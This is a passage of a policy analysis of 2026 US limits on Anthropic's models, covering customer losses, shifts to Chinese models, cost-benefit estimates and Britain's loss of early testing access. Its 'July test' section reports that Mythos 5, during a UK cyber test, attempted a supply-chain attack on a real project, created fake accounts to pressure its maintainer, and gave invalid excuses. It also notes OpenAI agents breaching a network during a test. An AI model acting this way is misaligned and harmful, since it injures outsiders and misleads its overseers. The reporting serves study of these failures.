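Legion LegalTech, the legal software company that sued over the order, is the only customer to have described its losses in court. HSF Kramer notes that Legion's complaint stressed the harm to its Canadian teams. Companies asking a court for urgent help have reason to describe the harm in strong terms, and Legion dropped the case before anyone tested its account. Its claim that losing Fable 5 threatened the company's existence is hard to assess because the model had been public for only three days.

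A company could still have relied on Fable 5 without anyone deciding to. Greenberg Traurig points out that some business software switches automatically to a developer's newest model. If a sales platform moved to Fable 5 on 9 June, its requests could have started failing on the evening of 12 June, and staff using the platform might not have known which model it ran on.

Greenberg Traurig advised customers to trace every tool and automated agent that could call a restricted model, then block those calls or send them elsewhere. Opus 4.8 was an obvious substitute, but before switching, a company might have to check that the replacement met its commitments to customers, its data-handling rules and any industry regulations. The firm also recommended recording when access to the restricted model stopped and which model replaced it. A small company might do all this in an afternoon, but a bank with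 hundreds of internal tools could need longer than the order lasted.

Multinational teams would have faced a harder problem if Anthropic had managed to restore the models for Americans alone. For example, a Boston company whose coding tool serves local engineers, a Canadian on a work visa and a team in Bangalore would have had to sort its users by nationality and keep the foreigners' requests away from Fable 5, including requests passed on by an automated agent. Anthropic's complete shutdown spared its customers that work. A better-prepared developer might shift much of the work of complying with the next order onto its customers.

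HSF Kramer told businesses to review their supplier contracts and plan for suddenly losing a model. Anthropic warned investors that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts, though Nolan reports that warning in connection with the Pentagon dispute. The number of customers that have changed their contracts isn't public. A company that keeps a second supplier's model tested and ready pays for it every year, even if the government never issues another order. The backup also protects it against ordinary outages and price rises, so the limits account for only part of that expense.

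### Have customers moved to other models?

The best public data come from OpenRouter, a service that passes its customers' requests to models from many developers. It counts tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Asplund's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, the business news site Forkast, and a commentary in Fortune (2026) all use its figures.

| Source | Period | Chinese models' share |
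|---|---|---|
| Asplund | From March to the summer | From a small fraction to over 50% of usage (open-source models) |
| Forkast | Around GPT-5.6's limited release | 46.4% of tokens, against 35.7% for American models |
| Fortune | Mid-July | 58% of tokens used by American companies |
| Fortune | August | Over 60% of all tokens |

The figures don't match exactly, but they all show a large move to Chinese models on this one service. The growth began in March, three months before the order, which doesn't fit well with Forkast's explanation that companies are using the models to get round the American restrictions. Fortune's commentary argues that American companies are choosing Chinese models for the price. The investor Tunguz finds that use of open models jumps whenever developers release new ones, so a rise in July could be due to a launch.

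OpenRouter is also a poor guide to the whole market. Its customers want to switch easily between models, and its figures leave out companies that buy directly from Anthropic. Counting tokens gives cheap models more weight than counting money would. According to Asplund, the shift to cheaper models cut OpenRouter's revenue per token by about 60%. Chinese developers can therefore supply most of the tokens while American ones collect most of the money, and Anthropic's sales rose over the same months.

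Linthicum predicted in June that foreign customers might move to models made in their own countries, which he thought possible in China but not in Europe. No comparable data show a move to European models so far. To detect an effect of the order, researchers would need each customer's country and spending before and after 12 June. If foreign companies cut their spending on Anthropic's models more than American companies did, and more than they cut their spending on OpenAI's, the order would be a likely cause. Anthropic has those records but hasn't published them.

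### Comparing the costs with the harm

A successful attack on infrastructure could cost far more than any of these losses. *Business Blackout* (2015), a report by the insurance market Lloyd's and researchers at the University of Cambridge, estimated that a hypothetical cyberattack cutting off power to 93 million people in the north-eastern United States would cause $243 billion in damage, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version. Real attacks have so far cost less. The White House put the worldwide damage from NotPetya, destructive Russian software that spread from Ukraine in 2017, at about $10 billion.

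A limit is worthwhile if the reduction in the chance of an attack, multiplied by the damage the attack would do, is greater than the limit's cost. The table shows the smallest reduction that would justify each of three assumed costs.

| Total cost of the limit | Attack costing $10 billion | Attack costing $243 billion | Attack costing $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 2 percentage points | 0.08 | 0.02 |
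| $1 billion | 10 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| $5 billion | 50 | 2 | 0.5 |

Supporters of the limits can point out that some of these numbers are tiny. Even a limit that cost $1 billion would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of the Lloyd's blackout by half a percentage point. They can add that the comparison treats all losses alike, although a software company can recover from a bad month more easily than a hospital patient can from a power cut. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its own prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

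But nobody has measured how much any of the 2026 limits reduced the risk, and even a small number in the table may be hard to reach. If the Lloyd's attack has a 1% chance of happening in any year, its chance over 18 days is about 0.05%. Removing that risk completely would be worth about $120 million, roughly the low estimate of Anthropic's lost sales. An 18-day order can be worth much more than that only if it makes infrastructure safer after it ends, for example because defenders finish repairs while it is in force.

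The June order did little of that, since American defenders also lost access to Mythos 5 for the first two weeks. If the repairs lost because of the order mattered more than the attacks it prevented, the order increased the risk, and no estimate of the damage from an attack, however large, could justify it.

The narrower limits are easier to defend on these terms. Restricting Mythos 5 to vetted organisations cost Anthropic some sales to a fairly small group of customers, and the model had capabilities that attackers couldn't get elsewhere that summer. Excluding vetted foreign organisations as well is harder to justify without evidence that they were likely to leak access.

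### Whether the damage lasts

So far, the costs to the two developers appear to have been small and brief. Anthropic's models became available again, its revenue grew, and investors paid more for its shares than Anthropic had expected. FutureSearch estimated that half to three-quarters of the damage to its worst-case forecasts disappeared once the order ended.

It expected the rest to remain, because investors had learned that the government could switch off Anthropic's best product. When Lutnick lifted the controls, he wrote that his department could reimpose them if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Sobhan. HSF Kramer questioned whether businesses outside the United States should rely on American AI at all under those conditions. Linthicum expected the company and the government to make up within 48 hours and fall out again six weeks later. They did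 not make up that quickly, and no second shutdown is publicly known, but customers who heard such forecasts had to plan for one.

To make another shutdown less likely, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would rate a jailbreak by how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to find and use. The jailbreak that led to the June order would presumably have scored low on the first measure, since much weaker models gave the same results. But the scale will reassure customers only if officials agree to follow it.

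Lost trust also takes time to show up in sales figures. A company on a yearly contract that began in May 2026 may not reconsider its supplier until the following spring, and one that chose a Chinese model for a new product isn't counted among Anthropic's lost customers. The small losses from the June order are a poor guide to the effects of another, because Fable 5 was only three days old at the time. By December companies had had five months to build it into their products, so losing it for 18 days again would disrupt far more of them.

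## What the limits cost allies and diplomacy

The 2026 limits cut allied governments and companies off from models they had been testing or hoped to use for defence. Britain's losses are the best documented, because UK AISI had been testing American models before their release and had no access to one of them in September.

### What UK AISI's testing had contributed

Rishi Sunak's government founded the institute in November 2023. It has no legal power to demand access to a model, so it relies on developers' goodwill, and only new legislation could change that, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out. The institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. It also wrote Inspect, a free set of tools for testing models. Several other national institutes and independent testers, including some in the United States, now use it. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies,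 often with British help.

The institute also advises British ministers. On 29 November, the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it, though the institute called this highly uncertain. Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs the next day, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). A government with its own testers can check what developers and Washington tell it about a model, but it loses much of that ability if the testers can't get the newest models.

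### Losing Mythos 5.1 and getting access back

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the UK AI Security Institute, although similar American organisations had received it, according to Kelly. Stan reported that the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access. The Cabinet Office said that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic" (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). The statement may have been mild because the government hoped to settle the matter in private.

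Others in Britain were more alarmed. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, described fears that only Washington would get to review frontier models. But at the time, other companies were still supplying their models early, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026), and Jones reported that the institute had tested OpenAI's Astra that same week. The fears looked more reasonable two weeks later, when Politico reported the White House's request, which also covered OpenAI.

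Burnham had met President Trump at the United Nations two days before that report. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days from the report until access was restored. That was 40 days after the release of Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic released the next version 29 days later. Even if the institute received Mythos 5.1 on the day of the reversal, it had lost the chance to report faults before customers started using the model.

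The harm from this one gap was probably small, because at first only vetted American organisations could use Mythos 5.1. More seriously, Britain can no longer count on early access. It regained access through a minister's private lobbying, and neither government has published terms that would prevent another request. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to do more work that doesn't depend on unreleased models, such as setting requirements for British companies that test AI and researching how to trace what AI agents do.

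Britain continued to call for regulation after it regained access. The day after the reversal, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was due to say that frontier developers could not be left to regulate themselves, according to Butcher. He also planned to tighten the rules on how operators of critical infrastructure report AI-related breaches. Trump has argued that American developers should largely police themselves.

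Burnham went further on 30 November, telling MPs that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, perhaps from inside the companies. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems. Burnham wants a deal on this in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

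Burnham told the same committee that developers should concentrate models "in the hands of good actors" and not make them available to bad ones, so he does not object to restricted access in itself. American officials could defend their own limits with the same argument, but they disagree with Britain about whether a trusted foreign institute should have to wait for access.

### The July test

In July, models that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing for hacking ability acted against real people outside the test. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. This was an attempted supply-chain attack, which hides harmful code in software that other people will install. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.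 The model was running without its safety filters, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

The institute's researchers then replayed the episode in simulations to find out why it happened. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. Anthropic concluded from its own study that the model had shown severe overreach and dishonesty, according to *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026).

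Supporters of independent testing can cite this work because it found a fault that matters to every customer. A company that lets an agent work unsupervised for hours needs to know whether the agent will attack strangers and then make excuses for it. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other developers' models, though the problem was especially pronounced in Mythos 5. An outside institute can run the same test on competing models and publish the comparison, while a developer has less reason to do so.

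Supporters of tighter limits can cite the same incident. A foreign government's institute was testing a powerful model with internet access and its safeguards off, and failed to keep the model inside the test. An American official could reasonably ask why the same institute should receive a more capable, unreleased model five weeks later.

No official is known to have made that argument. The official who explained the September request spoke of American companies and securing American systems, and IBTimes UK noted that Anthropic had not linked the exclusion to the July findings. The argument would also apply to Americans, because keeping a model in the United States does not ensure that it stays contained. OpenAI's own agents broke into another company's network during a test that same month.

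Both incidents are better reasons to set conditions for testers than to exclude foreign ones. The AI Security Institute says it has since done extensive work on isolating its test systems and monitoring the models inside them. American officials could ask for proof of those protections before a developer sends a model to the institute in London, and could ask American testers for the same proof.

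### Who had the models and who waited

The first Mythos model alarmed allied governments well before the June order. Finance ministers and central bankers held crisis meetings about what it might do to the financial system, according to Jones. Canada's finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, said it was serious enough for all of them to pay attention. These governments wanted their own banks and utilities to have the model for the same reason American officials did.

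There is no public list of the foreign banks, power companies or hospitals that received the models, so the waiting times in the table come from announcements about groups of organisations.

| Model | Foreign organisations with early access | How long others abroad waited |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Britain from the start; Australia, Canada, the EU, New Zealand and South Korea by early June | Eight weeks for those that joined Project Glasswing on 2 June |
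| Mythos 5 | Glasswing partners, for three days | From 12 June until some time after 1 July |
| Fable 5 | The public, for three days | 19 days, the same as Americans |
| GPT-5.6 | None known among the first 20 or so partners | Up to five weeks, the same as most Americans |
| Mythos 5.1 | None | Ten weeks, if the limit ended when Mythos 5.2 came out |

The first of these waits had little to do with nationality, because Anthropic chose to start with a small group and the White House's objections in April held back American applicants too. The June order did less damage to existing foreign partners than its wording suggests, because they kept access to Mythos Preview. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was hurt more because it had only just secured access to Mythos 5.

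The ten weeks without Mythos 5.1 are harder to defend as a short delay, because by then Anthropic had been vetting foreign partners for months and the export controls had ended on 30 June.

Dependence on American models is also a problem for defence planning. Britain's NCSC has started Cyber Shield, a programme that will use frontier AI to attack British systems in exercises and to defend them, according to SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders*. If the programme relies on an American model, the US government could interrupt it by sending the developer a letter. Security executives told SC Media UK that companies should treat AI models like cloud providers, as outside services that may fail. One said that hardly anyone had tested what would happen if a model became unavailable.

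Attacks on allies increased in the autumn. Burnham told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the NCSC in November than in the previous six months combined. The Straits Times reported that one of them hit the ministry that handles British pensions and benefits. But there is no public evidence that an allied organisation was breached because it lacked a restricted model, and basic security would have stopped nearly all the attacks the NCSC had seen.

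### Domestic models: money and statements

Allied leaders reacted to the June order with speeches about trust, dependence and the need for several suppliers. Their governments were already paying for alternatives through the programmes in the table, all of which began before 2026.

| Place | Programme | Start | Public money | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | InvestAI | February 2025 | €20 billion planned for very large AI data centres | Computing power |
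| EU | OpenEuroLLM | February 2025 | Most of a €37.4 million budget | Open models for European languages |
| India | IndiaAI Mission | March 2024 | About $1.25 billion over five years | Computing power and Indian models |
| Canada | Sovereign AI Compute Strategy | December 2024 | Up to C$2 billion, including C$240 million for the model developer Cohere | Computing power |
| Japan | GENIAC | February 2024 | Help with developers' computing costs | Japanese models |
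| United Arab Emirates | Falcon | 2023 | Funding for a state research institute | Open models |
| Saudi Arabia | Humain | May 2025 | Investment by the state's wealth fund | Data centres and Arabic models |

The limits can't have caused these programmes, though they may help ministers defend the spending. To count the money as a cost of the limits, researchers would have to find programmes that governments started or enlarged in response to the limits.

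The programmes could not have replaced the missing models in June either. Most of their money goes to data centres, and little goes to models. The whole five-year budget of India's programme equals about a week of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. In UK AISI's comparisons of hacking ability, the strongest open-weight models were Chinese. An ally that wanted a substitute within months therefore had to consider a Chinese model, even though the policy was meant partly to keep ahead of China.

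Countries outside the closest alliances, such as India, may worry more. In the Indian newsletter Technopolitik, Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* argues that the American scheme will become compulsory in practice because taking part gives a developer a competitive advantage. Reddy adds that the scheme leaves countries unsure who will get frontier models and strengthens the case for AI sovereignty, meaning national control over the AI a country depends on. This is one analyst's view, not Indian government policy.

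Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models on the European market and restrict the sale of dangerous ones, powers that Britain lacks. They probably didn't cover Mythos 5.1 in September, because Anthropic was offering the model only to American organisations. The Act does little to help European governments get access to a model that isn't sold in Europe.

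### Joint work on AI safety

American and British testers kept working together after the June order, and in July UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published a joint assessment of Kimi K3. The Five Eyes intelligence agencies also issued a shared warning about AI hacking in June. There is no public sign of a break, but intelligence agencies don't announce what they stop sharing, so outsiders would probably miss a small loss of trust.

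Political agreements were less successful. G7 leaders were still discussing a "trusted partners" scheme when their June summit ended, and President Macron of France expected progress within weeks. Eleven weeks later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, the model that allies most wanted, only to American organisations, so any such scheme in place by then didn't cover it.

In November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). France, Canada, Anthropic and OpenAI signed, but the United States did not. The limits probably don't explain its absence, because it had also refused to sign the declaration at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, more than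 a year before the first limit. But the limits may have weakened the companies' promises, because a developer that holds a model back from foreign testers at the US government's request can say that testing was not yet appropriate.

American policy was moving in more than one direction. Two days before the report that Britain had its access back, Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. The Straits Times, carrying a Reuters report, interpreted the reversal as a sign of a softer American position on international safety work. Burnham also wants developers to report incidents quickly, so the two governments may agree more easily on incident reporting than on independent verification.

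The episode may weaken Britain's bargaining position. In 2027 it will be asking the United States to accept common safety rules while depending on American goodwill for its institute's access. A British minister might push less hard for the rules so as not to risk that access. Burnham's speech in November suggests that this hasn't happened so far.

### The American reply

Supporters of the limits can reply that the delays were short and that allies still get the fixes to shared software. For example, a hospital in Leeds can install an update the same day as one in Denver.

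The reply is weaker for systems that only the ally uses, such as a national benefits system. Suppose a foreign agency receives a model ten weeks after the Americans do. If it had received the model when they did, it might have found a flaw in its own software on the first day and written a patch within two weeks. If its offices then patched half of the remaining machines every 43 days, the 2025 median from the earlier example, about 60% would have been patched by the end of the ten weeks, whereas with the delay all of them remain vulnerable until then.

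That 60% is an upper estimate of the agency's loss, because the agency may already have found the flaw with Mythos Preview or a public model, and attackers may never find it.

American software repairs also don't help testers. UK AISI wanted access to Mythos 5.1 so it could look for faults in the model itself, which it could not have found from patches to Windows or Linux. American agencies could have shared the findings of their own review, but neither government has said whether they did.

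### Ways to lower the cost

Governments could agree on a shared list of defenders. Project Glasswing came close to this in early June, when it had vetted partners in more than 15 countries. The US government's list of 26 June and the first release of Mythos 5.1 then left out everyone abroad. The G7 discussed a shared list, but none is publicly known. Officials could start with the foreign organisations that Anthropic has already vetted and add those whose software is used in American infrastructure.

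Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning service, already gives customers results without direct access to the model. A foreign bank that uses it gets much of the defensive benefit of Mythos 5, and an attacker who breaks into the bank can steal much less than if the bank had direct access. The service doesn't suit testers, who need to query the model themselves.

American and British testers have together broken AI safeguards and assessed a Chinese model. They could also examine an unreleased American model at the same time, on computers in the United States if officials worry about leaks. If each review takes three weeks, running them in parallel would let Britain finish three weeks sooner without delaying the Americans. The White House asked for the reviews to happen one after the other and has not publicly explained why they couldn't overlap.

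Executive Order 14409 gives federal agencies at most 30 days with a model before trusted partners receive it. The September request had no such deadline. If the same limit had applied from the release of Mythos 5.1, UK AISI would have received the model by 1 October, ten days before the reported reversal.

Fiona Phillips, a lawyer at the British firm Marks & Clerk, told SC Media UK that export controls on products such as chips generally set out the restrictions in advance, so businesses can plan. Officials who believe they face an emergency, as they did in June, may not be able to give weeks of warning. But routine reviews of new models are not emergencies, so the White House could tell allied governments its rules before a developer finishes its next model. It is not known to have done so in September, when the British public learned of the request from a news report.
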